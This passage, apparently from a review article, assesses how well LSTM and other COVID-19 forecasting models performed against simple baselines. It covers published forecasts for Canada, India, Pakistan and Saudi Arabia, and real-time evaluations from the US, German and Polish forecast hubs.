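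Their ranking is more reliable than the error figures themselves, because they tuned the rival networks in the same way. They tried up to 250 combinations of window length, network size and training time before varying other settings. But the system that chose a trend line after classifying the whole curve still had an advantage over a network chosen in advance.

Each run of a neural network gives a different result, so researchers can also select the best run. On India's chronological split, the LSTM's average RMSE was 35,540, with a standard deviation of 6,728. If that spread is entirely between runs and roughly normal, the best of 30 runs would have an RMSE of about 21,800, or 39% below the average. A researcher who published only that run would report a large improvement without having changed the network.

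Single runs also make rankings unreliable. The Bi-LSTM's error on the same test averaged 37,948, with a standard deviation of 6,301. With one run of each network, the Bi-LSTM would have the lower error about two times in five, despite its higher average. Even over 30 runs, the difference between the two averages is small enough to be due to chance. Chandra and colleagues reported results and their spreads for all 36 combinations of network, place, split and inputs, which lets readers check the conclusions.

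Khan and colleagues tried four hybrids but reported results only for the best one. The same selection can happen across a field. Suppose 100 teams each invent a variant that is exactly as good as an ordinary LSTM. About 50 will get a lower error than the ordinary LSTM by chance, and if only those 50 publish, every published paper will report an improvement.

### Is a one-day forecast enough?

The researchers could reply that they promised only short-term forecasts and shouldn't be faulted for failing to predict the next wave. This is reasonable within limits. A laboratory planning the next day's shifts could use a good one-day forecast, and one-day errors are the right way to judge it.

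However, persistence is usually most accurate one day ahead, so limiting a forecast to one day makes comparison with that baseline more necessary. Most of tomorrow's cumulative total is also known today, as 99% of it was in the example of the 100,000 cases. A useful one-day forecast has to predict the new cases more accurately than the previous day's count or the count from the same day a week earlier.

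The papers' conclusions also tend to extend beyond the next day. Shahid and colleagues recommended the Bi-LSTM for pandemic planning and management, and Chandra and colleagues followed their four-day test with a two-month outlook. Evidence from one forecast horizon cannot support claims about another because, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, the useful inputs, the achievable accuracy and the best methods can all differ between short and long horizons.

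### The minimum for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of an LSTM with simpler methods would need at least the following:

1. The researcher fixes the target, the horizons and the error measure before running any model, and scores new cases even if the model forecasts totals.
2. The split is by date. No training window has a target day after the cut-off. Test windows may use inputs from before it, because a forecaster would have had those counts.
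3. Scaling, smoothing and decomposition use only data available on each forecast date. This includes using the counts as first published, where old versions exist.
4. Model settings come from a validation period between the training and test periods. The researcher uses the test period once.
5. Forecasts start from many dates, covering rises, peaks and declines. Every model gets the same latest counts on each date. ARIMA is normally refitted every time, while networks often take in new counts without retraining, so the paper should state what each model did.
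6. The rivals include persistence, the same day last week, and a properly tuned ARIMA or smoothing model, all scored on the same days.
7. Each network runs many times from different starting weights, and the paper reports the average, the spread and every model tried. The models should also train on the same kind of error where possible. Hewamalage and colleagues found papers that ranked methods by MAE after training only their own method to minimise it.

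A short series limits testing as well as training. With 100 days of data, 60 of them for training, and a new two-week forecast every seven days, only four forecasts fit. They start on days 60, 67, 74 and 81, probably all in the same wave, and there is no validation period. A researcher in May 2020 could have added test cases by repeating the exercise in many countries, but countries whose first waves rose and fell together would have provided less evidence than the same number of independent test cases.

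## Early published forecasts and what happened afterwards

Some papers also included forecasts for dates after their data ended. These forecasts can be checked against later counts, and this check doesn't depend on how the researchers split the series into training and test data. The forecasts extended weeks or months ahead, usually much further than the researchers had tested their models.

### Canada

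*Time Series Forecasting of COVID-19 transmission in Canada Using LSTM Networks* (Chimmula and Zhang, 2020) used data up to 31 March 2020, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the series began on 22 January, when the Johns Hopkins data starts, it covered 70 days, including 14 for testing. Chimmula and Zhang note that consistent Canadian data started only in early February, which would leave about 12 days for testing.

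They reported an RMSE of 34.83 and an accuracy of 93.4% for short-term forecasts. They don't define accuracy, but it may be 100% minus an average percentage error. If so, the error was 6.6%, and 34.83 is 6.6% of about 530, a plausible number of daily cases for late March but too low for the running total. For "long-term" forecasts, the RMSE was 45.70 and the accuracy 92.67%. The longest horizon they list is 14 days, so the test doesn't show how accurate forecasts for the summer would be.

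Chimmula and Zhang used this model to predict that Canada's outbreak would peak within two weeks and end within three months, around June 2020. They added that small clusters might appear until December.

The forecast date of the peak was nearly right. *COVID-19 epidemiology in Canada from January to December 2020* (2021), citing the Public Health Agency of Canada, puts the peak of the first wave in mid-April. Chandra and colleagues give 2 May as the peak in daily cases and call the forecast "somewhat close". A backlog of late reports can produce a single-day maximum, so mid-April is probably the better date. *Effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases in Canada* (2022), by the agency's researchers Ogden, Turgeon and colleagues, describes a chart in which the first wave peaks in March. A March peak is hard to reconcile with the other two dates, and with Chimmula and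 Zhang's statement that cases were still rising when their data ended.

However, the paper also contains contrary predictions. Chimmula and Zhang wrote that cases would soon grow exponentially despite social distancing, and a second LSTM, trained on Italian data, predicted exponential growth within ten days. They also wrote that cases would soon decline if Canadians followed the rules strictly. With such varied predictions, at least one was likely to look accurate afterwards.

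The end date was wrong. By 17 August 2020, Canada had reported 122,392 cases, according to *Model-based forecasting for Canadian COVID-19 data*, and by 5 December it had reported 408,921. About 70% of the December total therefore came after mid-August, which is far more than a few small clusters. Ogden and colleagues count five national waves up to April 2022:

| Wave | Peak | Daily cases per 100,000 people |
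|---|---|---|
| First | Spring 2020 | 5 |
| Second | January 2021 | 23 |
| Third | April 2021 | 23 |
| Fourth | September 2021 | 13 |
| Fifth | January 2022 | 108 |

Chimmula and Zhang predicted that the pandemic would end in June, but there was only a lull between waves. Musulin and colleagues judged the June date accurate for the first wave, with some justification, because the reproduction number was below 1 for most of May and June and cases fell. A hospital that had planned for the end of the pandemic would still have been unprepared for the next wave.

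In spring 2020, there was already enough information to see that the epidemic was unlikely to end for good in June. Ogden and colleagues explain that when each infected person infects about two others, more than half the population must become immune before the epidemic starts to come under control without restrictions. Canada's 122,392 reported cases were about 0.3% of its population. Even if there had been 20 infections for every reported case, only about 6.5% of Canadians would have had the virus. Cases had fallen because people were avoiding one another, and could rise again when people stopped. In surveys, the share of Canadians who said they kept their distance fell from 84% early in the pandemic to 47% in August, around the time the reproduction number rose above 1 again.

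Chimmula and Zhang presented their LSTM's lack of epidemiological assumptions as an advantage, but it also meant that the model did not account for immunity. They recognised that government decisions would greatly affect the outbreak and that the small dataset made forecasting hard. More data from the same spring would have done little to help predict when the outbreak would end, because it would have contained no example of restrictions being lifted.

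### India

Chandra and colleagues used data up to 27 September 2021 to forecast cases for October and November. They predicted a steady decline in daily cases and a low likelihood of another wave. They also urged the authorities to be vigilant because of new variants.

This outlook came from an LSTM and a Bi-LSTM trained on a random split of the data. A random split is a poor way to test forecasting, but it doesn't harm a forecast that starts after all the data, and it lets the network train on some of the most recent days. The outlook did not include the encoder-decoder LSTM, although that model's error on the random split was about half as large.

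The forecast correctly predicted that cases would fall. India's health ministry reported more than 20,000 new cases a day at the start of October and fewer than 10,000 by the end of November. This decline was easier to predict than Canada's peak, because cases had already fallen far from May's high of about 400,000 a day. A persistence forecast would have missed the decline, but a simple downward trend line would also have predicted it.

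Omicron was first reported in late November 2021, according to Statistics Canada's *Provisional death counts and excess mortality, January 2020 to April 2022*, just as the forecast period ended. In late January 2022, India was reporting more than 300,000 new cases a day, and the forecasting paper came out during this wave, on 28 January. The outlook did not cover January, so the wave does not count as a missed forecast, but it shows how quickly a correct forecast of decline could become useless for planning.

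Indian case data from before October could not have revealed Omicron. Ogden and colleagues estimated its basic reproduction number, the value when nobody is immune, at about 10, compared with 5 to 7 for the earlier Delta variant. They also estimated that two vaccine doses were about 90% effective against infection with Delta but no more than 30% against Omicron. Chandra and colleagues based their warning about variants on their own judgement, since the networks used for the outlook received only past case counts.

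Chandra and colleagues found that the forecast for Delhi varied more between runs than the one for India as a whole. They attribute this to the number of earlier peaks, several in Delhi and two in India as a whole. If they are right, the narrower range for India may mean only that the networks had fewer epidemic patterns to learn from. It is not evidence that a third national wave was less likely.

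### Pakistan and Saudi Arabia

Some ARIMA forecasts had larger errors over shorter periods. Yousaf and colleagues, whose work Chandra and colleagues review, used ARIMA to forecast confirmed cases in Pakistan. They expected the total to grow by a factor of 2.7 by the end of May 2020, with a 95% prediction interval of 5,681 to 33,079. Pakistan had reported about 70,000 cases by then, more than twice the upper limit.

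An ordinary ARIMA interval is symmetrical, so the central forecast was probably near the midpoint, 19,380, and the starting total near 7,200. If so, the standard error was about 7,000 cases and the outcome was seven standard errors above the forecast. A 95% interval should miss one time in 20, but a miss this large means the model's assumptions about how far the epidemic could depart from its recent path were wrong.

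The error in the growth rate was smaller. If the forecast covered about six weeks, it implied average growth of 2.4% a day, compared with an actual rate of about 5.6%. *Analysis and forecasts for trends of COVID-19 in Pakistan using Bayesian models* (2021) suggests that the trend may have changed after the lockdown, which an ARIMA model fitted to April's counts could not have predicted.

A shorter horizon allowed a much narrower range. In *Forecasting COVID-19 in Pakistan*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2020) fitted ARIMA to data up to 24 June and forecast 231,239 cases by 4 July, with an interval of 219,648 to 242,832. This interval was about 5% either side of the central forecast, compared with about 70% for Yousaf and colleagues' end-of-May interval, which was still too narrow.

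In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, the forecast was too high. Alzahrani, Aljamaan and Al-Fakih (2020), in *Forecasting the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic in Saudi Arabia*, used data up to 20 April and predicted that the country might reach 7,668 new cases a day within four weeks. *Estimating COVID-19 cases in Makkah region of Saudi Arabia* gives the model as ARIMA with $p=2$, $d=1$ and $q=1$, and the target date as 21 May. Saudi Arabia reported 2,532 cases that day, about a third of the predicted number.

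It is fair to compare Alzahrani and colleagues' figure with the outcome, even though their abstract gives it as what may happen "if stringent precautionary and control measures are not implemented". They could argue that good control measures explain the difference, but that condition was not part of the calculation. An ARIMA model of past cases has no input for control measures and can only extend the recent trend, including the effect of whatever measures were in force at the time. Their title also describes the forecast as being made "under current public health interventions".

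Alkahtani, Alakeel and colleagues (2020) used the same type of model in *The Current Situation of COVID-19 in Saudi Arabia* but got a very different result. Using data up to 26 April, six days more than Alzahrani and colleagues used, they forecast 3,931 cases a day by the end of the fourth week. This was about half the other forecast but also too high, about 55% above the count for 21 May. The extra six days of data may account for some of the gap between the two forecasts, and different model settings could account for the rest.

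### Why a close fit says little about a turning point

Very different epidemics can look almost the same in their first weeks. Take a simple logistic curve, in which the total $C(t)$ grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a final size $K$:

$$C(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{C_0} - 1\right)e^{-rt}}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting total and $r$ is the initial growth rate. The table shows two epidemics that both start with 1,000 cases and $r = 0.1$, or growth of about 10% a day. One ends at 50,000 cases and the other at 500,000.

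| Day | Total if $K$ = 50,000 | Total if $K$ = 500,000 | Gap, relative to the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,974 | 2,010 | 2% |
| 14 | 3,822 | 4,031 | 5% |
| 90 | 49,699 | 470,995 | 89% |

New cases peak on day 39 in the smaller epidemic and on day 62 in the larger one, but after two weeks their cumulative totals differ by only 5%. Chimmula and Zhang's 93.4% accuracy could mean a typical error of 6.6%. A model with that error could fit both curves about equally well, so its fit would be no reason to prefer one peak date to the other. Daily counts separate the two curves sooner but are noisier.

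Real epidemics are harder to forecast than this example, because $r$ and $K$ depend on behaviour and policy. In the example, a forecaster who waited until day 39 would know which curve was right. In Canada, the second wave began after restrictions were lifted, so even a perfect fit to the whole first wave would not have predicted when the second would begin.

An LSTM also needs examples of what it is supposed to predict. Canada's series had no peak by 31 March, and a two-week test during the rise could only measure how well the network followed it. Chimmula and Zhang attribute the predicted peak to "simulations and data fitting", but they report no test in which the model predicted a peak that had already happened elsewhere. They could have cut off the Chinese series before its February peak and checked whether the model predicted it.

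Short series can still be useful. Bata, Carriveau and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 infected cases in Canada*, tested three short-term models and found that seven to ten weeks of data were enough to forecast total cases two weeks ahead with a normalised RMSE of 1% to 2%. Errors on running totals look small for the reasons given earlier, but the result suggests that Chimmula and Zhang, who had about that much data, may have had enough for a two-week forecast, but not for a three-month one.

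### Why these cases cannot rank the models

The LSTMs got a peak and a decline roughly right, while ARIMA missed by a factor of three or more. This doesn't show that the LSTMs were better, because the forecasts differed in almost everything else. The LSTM forecasts were for the timing or direction of an epidemic, so a wide range of case numbers would have counted as correct, whereas the ARIMA forecasts were for a specific number on a specific date. If Chimmula and Zhang had published a total for the end of August, it might have been as far off as the Pakistani forecast.

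The type of model also didn't determine how accurate the forecasts were in Pakistan. *Forecasting daily new infections, deaths and recovery cases due to COVID-19* compares the ARIMA forecast with one from a vector autoregressive model, which predicts cases, deaths and recoveries together from the past values of all three. The vector autoregressive forecast was closer to the recorded data, even though both models are linear.

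The same model can be accurate for one target and far off for another. Chandra and colleagues describe a US forecast by Velásquez and Lara, who used Gaussian process regression, a method that fits a smooth curve with a range of uncertainty. The model predicted 132,074 deaths and 1,157,796 infections by mid-July 2020. By then the US had reported about 139,000 deaths, so the death forecast was only 5% too low, but reported cases had passed 3.5 million, three times the infection forecast.

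Chandra and colleagues listed the Pakistani and Saudi failures in a paper that proposed LSTMs for India, and the failures helped to explain why a new method was needed. They also noted that the US forecast came close on deaths, so they did not report only failures. But their examples are not a random sample of the forecasts published in 2020, and unremarkable forecasts are less likely to appear in such a list.

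Publication dates also make it hard to rank these forecasts fairly. The Canadian paper appeared on 8 May 2020, after the predicted peak, and the Saudi one appeared online on 8 June, after its target date. The Saudi forecast was already badly wrong by then, which suggests that nobody had adjusted it to fit the outcome. But other researchers may have dropped forecasts that had already failed, and readers would not know. A fair ranking needs many forecasts of the same target, for the same places and dates, all submitted before the outcome is known, and it must include the ones that turn out badly. Public forecasting hubs began collecting such forecasts in 2020.

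## Forecasts submitted in real time to public hubs

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was the largest public forecasting hub. Most of its models predicted cases less accurately than a persistence baseline, which repeats the latest weekly count. Forecasts of deaths were better. The hub included a few neural networks, usually as one component of a larger system.

### How the US hub worked

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the hub in April 2020 with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Any team could enter by briefly describing its method and uploading a file of forecasts each week. The hub did not store the teams' code. In their paper on the dataset, Cramer and colleagues count 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

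Teams expressed their uncertainty as quantiles. If a team's 0.9 quantile is 5,000 cases, the team thinks there is a 90% chance that the count will be 5,000 or lower. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are the ends of the 95% prediction interval.

The hub added two forecasts of its own, the persistence baseline and an ensemble. The ensemble took the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile, so one absurd forecast had little effect. For example, if five teams gave 1,100, 1,200, 1,300, 1,500 and 9,000 cases as their 0.975 quantile, the ensemble's value would be 1,300, while an average would be 2,820. The hub averaged the death forecasts at first but switched to the median in July 2020.

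From February 2021, the hub also ran a "trained" ensemble that gave more weight to models with a good recent record. It forecast cases no better than the simple median. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the models' track records were too short and their submissions too irregular to weight them reliably.

### Cases: few models beat the baseline for states

Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts, submitted between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021, for horizons of one to four weeks. They used the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises wide prediction ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. Seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 did for the country as a whole. Six beat it at both levels: the hub's ensemble, LNQ-ens1, USC-SI_kJalpha, LANL-GrowthRate, Microsoft-DeepSTIA and CU-select.

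According to the abstract of Lopez and colleagues' paper, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but according to its discussion, few did. The difference may be partly due to geographic level. They evaluated 23 sets of forecasts for states and 22 for the nation. If both totals include the baseline, 11 of the other 21 national sets beat it, but only about a third of the other state sets did. The discussion therefore describes the state results better, and "most" is defensible only for the national ones.

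Most models' prediction intervals also contained fewer outcomes than they should have. Only LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic level, and the lowest coverage of any model was 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes. Coverage was worst when cases were rising. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time, and forecasts tended to be too low.

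Forecasts were usually worse for small counties than for states or the nation, even after adjustment for the size of the counts. Chance has a larger effect when there are few cases. County data gives a neural network thousands more series to learn from, but many are harder to predict.

### How a flat forecast won while cases were rising

Lopez and colleagues found that persistence, which predicts no change, beat most models while cases were rising or falling, even though it should be easiest to beat when cases are changing quickly. It did better because its range of uncertainty was wider.

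Suppose a state had 1,000 cases last week and has 1,500 this week. The baseline's median was 1,000, with a 95% interval from 400 to 1,600. A rival correctly predicted a rise, with a median of 1,200, but its interval ran only from 1,100 to 1,300. With just this one interval, the scores are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{WIS}_{\text{baseline}} &= \tfrac{1}{1.5}\left(\tfrac12 \times 500 + 0.025 \times 1{,}200\right) \approx 187,\\
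\text{WIS}_{\text{rival}} &= \tfrac{1}{1.5}\left(\tfrac12 \times 300 + 0.025 \times (200 + 40 \times 200)\right) \approx 237.
\end{aligned}
$$

The competing model's median was closer to the outcome, but its score was worse because the outcome fell far outside its interval. A model can therefore have a worse weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline even when its central forecast is more accurate. Most LSTM papers give only single-number forecasts, which can't be checked for this kind of overconfidence.

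The models were also poor at predicting whether cases would rise or fall. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as "increasing" if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count. Such forecasts were most common at the peaks, when cases were about to fall. Only three of the 26 models evaluated included an assumption that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Of these, only CU-select beat the baseline at both the state and national levels.

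In response, the hub cut its main ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks ahead to one in September 2021, and the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts on 22 December. The last set the CDC posted, at the start of the Omicron wave, had the worst WIS of the whole period. In most places, the reported count fell outside the 95% interval even one week ahead.

### The same hub, scored by percentage error

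Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, reached a similar result with a simpler measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of four-week-ahead case forecasts from 51 models. About two-thirds of the models had larger errors than the hub's persistence forecast, whose MAPE was 48%, and about one-third had larger errors than a straight line that continued the trend of the previous two weeks, whose MAPE was 54%.

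The results varied greatly between periods.

| Period | MAPE of persistence | Models that beat both baselines | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31% | 4 | Columbia_UNC-SurvCon, 14% |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37% | 13 | IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, 5% |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74% | 32 | USC-SI_kJalpha, 32% |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47% | 17 | LANL-GrowthRate, 28% |

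The models did best against persistence in spring and early summer 2021, when US cases fell to a low point. Percentage errors penalize persistence more when cases fall than when they rise. If cases halve over four weeks, repeating the old count gives an error of 100%, but if they double, the error is 50%. The choice of measure may therefore explain part of the models' success in this period.

Chharia and colleagues conclude that no type of model was inherently better. Each period had a different best performer, and each type had both successes and failures. Over the full period, ensembles did significantly better than the other types but not significantly better than the baselines.

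The comparison of model types is weak evidence about neural networks because the categories are mixed. Chharia and colleagues classify the hub's baseline as an ensemble and Microsoft-DeepSTIA, which contains a deep neural network, as an epidemiological model. A few very bad forecasts can also dominate a category's average. "Hybrid" models averaged a MAPE of 1,421% in the third period but 55% in the fourth.

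One set of averages also appears to be mislabeled. For the last period, the paper reports average errors of 92% for epidemiological models and 44% for machine learning models, and labels them as averages over models that beat a baseline. Both baselines had errors below 50%, so models that beat either one could not average 92%. The figures probably cover all models of each type.

The models also covered different weeks. A model needed forecasts for only 25% of the target dates to enter the ranking, and the MAPE ranking, unlike relative WIS, does not adjust for missed weeks.

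### The neural entries

IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, from the health data company IQVIA, is the clearest case of an unequal comparison. Its MAPE over the full timeline was 5%, against 31% for the next-best model. However, Chharia and colleagues note that its forecasts covered a short stretch in which cases did not change direction, and that the team stopped submitting to the hub after the second period. A persistence baseline might also have had a low error in those weeks, so judging the 5% requires the baseline's score for the same dates.

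The entry's name and team match those of a model that Gao, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tested on past data in *STAN*. The model represents states or counties as points in a network, with stronger links between large places that are close together. A graph attention layer learns how much weight to give each linked place, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) then processes the result over time. The inputs include case counts and insurance-claims data on diagnoses and hospital visits.

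Gao and colleagues also tried to compensate for the lack of past waves in the training data. They note that a neural network is unlikely to predict a decline if every series is still rising. During training, their model therefore estimates transmission and recovery rates, puts them into standard epidemic equations, and incurs a penalty if the resulting curve departs from the data. On data from 22 March to 10 June 2020, its mean squared error was up to 87% lower than that of the best competing model, equivalent to a 64% lower root mean squared error (RMSE). The test was retrospective, and 81 days of data is a short period for judging long-term forecasts.

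The table lists this and five other neural entries, with their real-time results on cases. Several of the entries include a compartmental model, which simulates how people move between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered.

| Entry | Neural component | Other components or inputs | Real-time result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQVIA_ACOE-STAN | GRU with graph attention | Insurance claims, epidemic equations | Lowest MAPE, over a short period |
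| LNQ-ens1 | Neural network | Two decision-tree models | Best on most WIS and coverage measures, until June 2021 |
| Microsoft-DeepSTIA | Network linking regions over time | Compartmental model | Beat the baseline for states and the nation |
| UVA-Ensemble | LSTM with mobility data | Autoregressive and compartmental models | Lost to persistence from September 2020 to February 2021 |
| MIT-Cassandra | Bi-LSTM | Three other models, one of them compartmental | Not among the five lowest MAPEs |
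| UpstateSU-GRU | GRU encoder-decoder | Mobility and county characteristics | Not among the five lowest MAPEs |

LNQ-ens1 forecast cases better than every other model, including the hub's ensemble, on most of the measures that Lopez and colleagues used. It combined a neural network with two models built in LightGBM, software that fits a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each week, its team weighted the three models by hand, based on their performance the week before.

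The LNQ-ens1 team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so it submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the evaluation period. Those forecasts include the difficult winter wave of 2020 but not Delta or Omicron, two of the three waves in which interval coverage fell sharply. Nobody can know whether the model's intervals would have been reliable in those two waves.

UpstateSU-GRU is the most similar of these entries to the networks in the retrospective papers. *A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases* (Zhang-James, Hess and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. An encoder reads 90 days of cases, deaths, mobility and estimated reproduction numbers for a US county, and a decoder forecasts the next 30 days. The network also receives 28 fixed facts about the county, such as its population density and rates of diabetes. It is a pooled model, trained on 1,983 counties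 together, so it had far more examples than a network trained on a single national series.

Zhang-James and colleagues report that their GRU model's case forecasts were at least as accurate as those of most hub models, including the ensemble. The comparison was retrospective, using forecasts for 23 and 30 November 2020, whereas the team first submitted to the hub on 4 January 2021. The team could therefore choose its network and settings after the other teams had submitted their November forecasts. The two dates are also only a week apart, so they cover almost the same stage of the winter wave.

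Zhang-James and colleagues also tested the network on 399 counties that it had not trained on, but over the same dates as the training counties. Cases in neighbouring counties often rise and fall together, so this is easier than forecasting a later period. For forecasts from 30 November, the correlation between forecast and actual cases across counties was 0.98 one day ahead and about 0.70 after 30 days. Much of this correlation probably reflects population. Los Angeles County reports more cases than a rural county on almost any day, so persistence would also have a high correlation. The network's death forecast from the same date was 76% too low in the typical county.

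The other two entries in the table contain the LSTM and Bi-LSTM themselves. From September 2020 to February 2021, UVA-Ensemble was the only ensemble with a higher MAPE than the persistence forecast. The hub received only the combined forecast from its three components, so we can't tell whether the LSTM was at fault or how it compared with the other two.

Lopez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether LNQ-ens1's success came from one of its models, a dataset, the hand-set weights or something else. To find out what the neural network contributed, the team would have to rerun the ensemble without it, or with ARIMA in its place and everything else the same, but the hub's records contain neither experiment.

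The real-time results show that systems containing neural networks could compete with the best alternatives, but that including a neural network did not guarantee that a system would beat a persistence forecast.

### Deaths: a target with advance warning

Models did better on deaths than on cases. Cramer and colleagues evaluated death forecasts over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and found that 18 of 28 models beat the baseline. The hub's ensemble was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline, and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

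Death forecasts probably did better than case forecasts mainly because people die some time after their infection is reported. If 2% of people with reported infections die about three weeks later, 50,000 new cases in a week would lead to about 1,000 deaths. All but four of the 28 models used case data. Case forecasters had no equally good early signal of infections. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasts of hospital admissions in France also did well and that they, too, generally used local case reports. But in September 2021, the US hub shortened its main ensemble's hospital forecasts from 28 days ahead to 14 because the longer ones were unreliable.

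The models' advantage over persistence grew with the horizon. Only 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, compared with 19 at four weeks. Persistence is hard to beat one week ahead because deaths change little in that time.

UpstateSU-GRU is not in this ranking. A model needed eligible submissions in at least 47 of the 79 weeks, and a team that started in January 2021 could have submitted in only about 42. Two other neural entries qualified: GT-DeepCOVID, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, and DeepGLEAM, which adds a neural network to a mechanistic model called GLEAM. Northeastern University's team also entered GLEAM without the neural network. UMass-MechBayes, another mechanistic model, had the best score of any single model.

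| Model | Relative WIS | Relative MAE | 95% interval coverage | 50% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% | 56% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.75 | 0.82 | 84% | 41% |
| GLEAM | 0.77 | 0.78 | 71% | 37% |
| DeepGLEAM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 91% | 70% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |

GT-DeepCOVID had 25% less error than the baseline, which is good evidence that a neural system can be useful in real time. UMass-MechBayes did clearly better, with 37% less error than the baseline.

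Comparing GLEAM with DeepGLEAM is the closest these results come to a test of adding a neural network. Their central forecasts were equally accurate, with a relative mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.78. DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals were much more reliable than GLEAM's, but its 50% intervals were too wide, containing 70% of outcomes. Its weighted interval score (WIS) was slightly worse overall. The comparison is imperfect because DeepGLEAM submitted about a quarter fewer forecasts and the two entries may have differed in other ways.

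### When another score reverses the ranking

Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, used many of the same death forecasts and found that most models did worse than the baseline. They looked only at 2021 and only at forecasts four weeks ahead. They compared the models only on 1,572 outcomes that every model had forecast, so differences in which forecasts each model submitted did not affect the comparison.

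Colonna and colleagues use a very different method from WIS to score uncertainty. They divide each forecast into six ranges at the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. If a model is well calibrated, 5% of outcomes should fall in the lowest range, 20% in the next, then 25%, 25%, 20% and 5%. A statistical test compares these shares with the actual ones, and its p-value is the model's calibration score. They then multiply this by a second score, which is higher for narrower forecasts.

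Calibration measured in this way ignores the size of a miss. An outcome one death above the top quantile counts the same as one 1,000 deaths above it, whereas WIS penalises the larger miss far more heavily. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking. The model epiforecasts-ensemble1 came first of 22 on the combined score, judging by the order in which Colonna and colleagues list the models. It came last of 28 in the ranking by Cramer and colleagues, with more than three times the baseline's error. A few very large misses could explain both results, although the two studies also covered different periods.

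On the combined score, the baseline came third and GT-DeepCOVID sixth, while DeepGLEAM was in the bottom third. GT-DeepCOVID therefore still did well under a different scoring method, but it no longer beat the persistence baseline. WIS is probably more useful to a hospital or health agency, because an error of 1,000 deaths matters more than an error of one.

### Germany and Poland

A European study suggests that cases were also hard to forecast outside the US and with models other than neural networks. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 15 models over 12 weeks, from January to the end of March 2021. None was a neural network. They included compartmental models, simulations of individual people and forecasts based on human judgement. The organisers had registered their evaluation plan in October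 2020, so they could not choose the measures to suit the results.

The simple baselines included persistence and a forecast that continued the latest weekly growth rate if cases had been rising or falling steadily. The table gives the average weighted interval score (WIS) for forecasts two weeks ahead.

| Target | Persistence | Continued growth | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 17,330 | 14,679 | 12,734 |
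| Cases, Poland | 22,709 | 22,165 | 16,241 |
| Deaths, Germany | 525 | 490 | 225 |
| Deaths, Poland | 275 | 284 | 137 |

The ensemble's error was 27% to 28% lower than that of persistence for cases and 50% to 57% lower for deaths. The choice of baseline can greatly change how accurate a model appears. In Germany, the ensemble's error for cases was only 13% lower than that of the continued-growth baseline.

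These 12 weeks were also relatively easy to forecast, because restrictions were fairly stable and cases moved in one direction for long stretches. In an earlier round, from October to December 2020, governments changed restrictions quickly and German cases levelled off, which favoured persistence forecasts. When Bracher and colleagues combined the two rounds, the ensemble no longer beat persistence on cases three and four weeks ahead, but it was still clearly better on deaths.

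Most models missed the turning points in cases. German cases began to rise again in late February 2021 as the more infectious Alpha variant spread. On 15 February, only one model predicted a rise, and it had already predicted upturns that did not happen. Two teams added the variant to their models on 1 March, after the rise had become visible. This changed one of their forecasts from the most optimistic of all to the most pessimistic.

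In Poland, two teams that simulated individual people correctly predicted that cases would peak around the start of April, while most other models forecast a continued rise. Both teams had expected the government to tighten restrictions, which it did on 27 March, and drew on their experience of earlier Polish measures.

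## Experiments that add mobility, density, weather and policy data

Several turning points that hub models missed followed a change in restrictions or the arrival of a new variant. Case counts reflect such changes only after a delay, so researchers have tried adding data on movement, weather, policy and symptoms. Some of these inputs improved forecasts, but few researchers ran the same model with and without the extra data.

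### What past counts leave out

Suppose there are five days between successive infections, so four weeks contain 5.6 rounds. With a reproduction number of 0.9, new infections fall to about 55% of their starting level. With 1.2, they rise to about 2.8 times that level:

$$0.9^{28/5} \approx 0.55, \qquad 1.2^{28/5} \approx 2.8.$$

A region with 1,000 new infections a day would have about 550 a day after four weeks if the reproduction number were 0.9, and about 2,800 if it were 1.2. If the reproduction number rises from 0.9 to 1.2 on the day of the forecast, perhaps because schools reopen, the counts up to that day may contain no sign of the change, and more years of the same counts would not solve this problem.

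Other data could help because infections take time to appear in the counts. Silver and Digamarthi (2023), in *Forecasting COVID-19 Case Counts Based on 2020 Ontario Data*, put the time from infection to a registered positive test at 3 to 28 days, with an average of about 14. A fall in movement today would therefore affect reported cases mainly over the next few weeks. Recent mobility data could improve a two-week forecast even if movement during those two weeks is unknown. The benefit should be smaller for a one-day forecast, because tomorrow's reports come mostly from infections well before today. Cases four weeks ahead also depend on future behaviour.

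Chandra and colleagues used only case counts in their networks for India, and listed the inputs they thought a better model would need. These included travel, lockdown levels, compliance with mask and other rules, local population density, income and state vaccination rates. They also wanted to include culture and lifestyle, but noted that nobody can quantify them.

### Fixed and changing inputs

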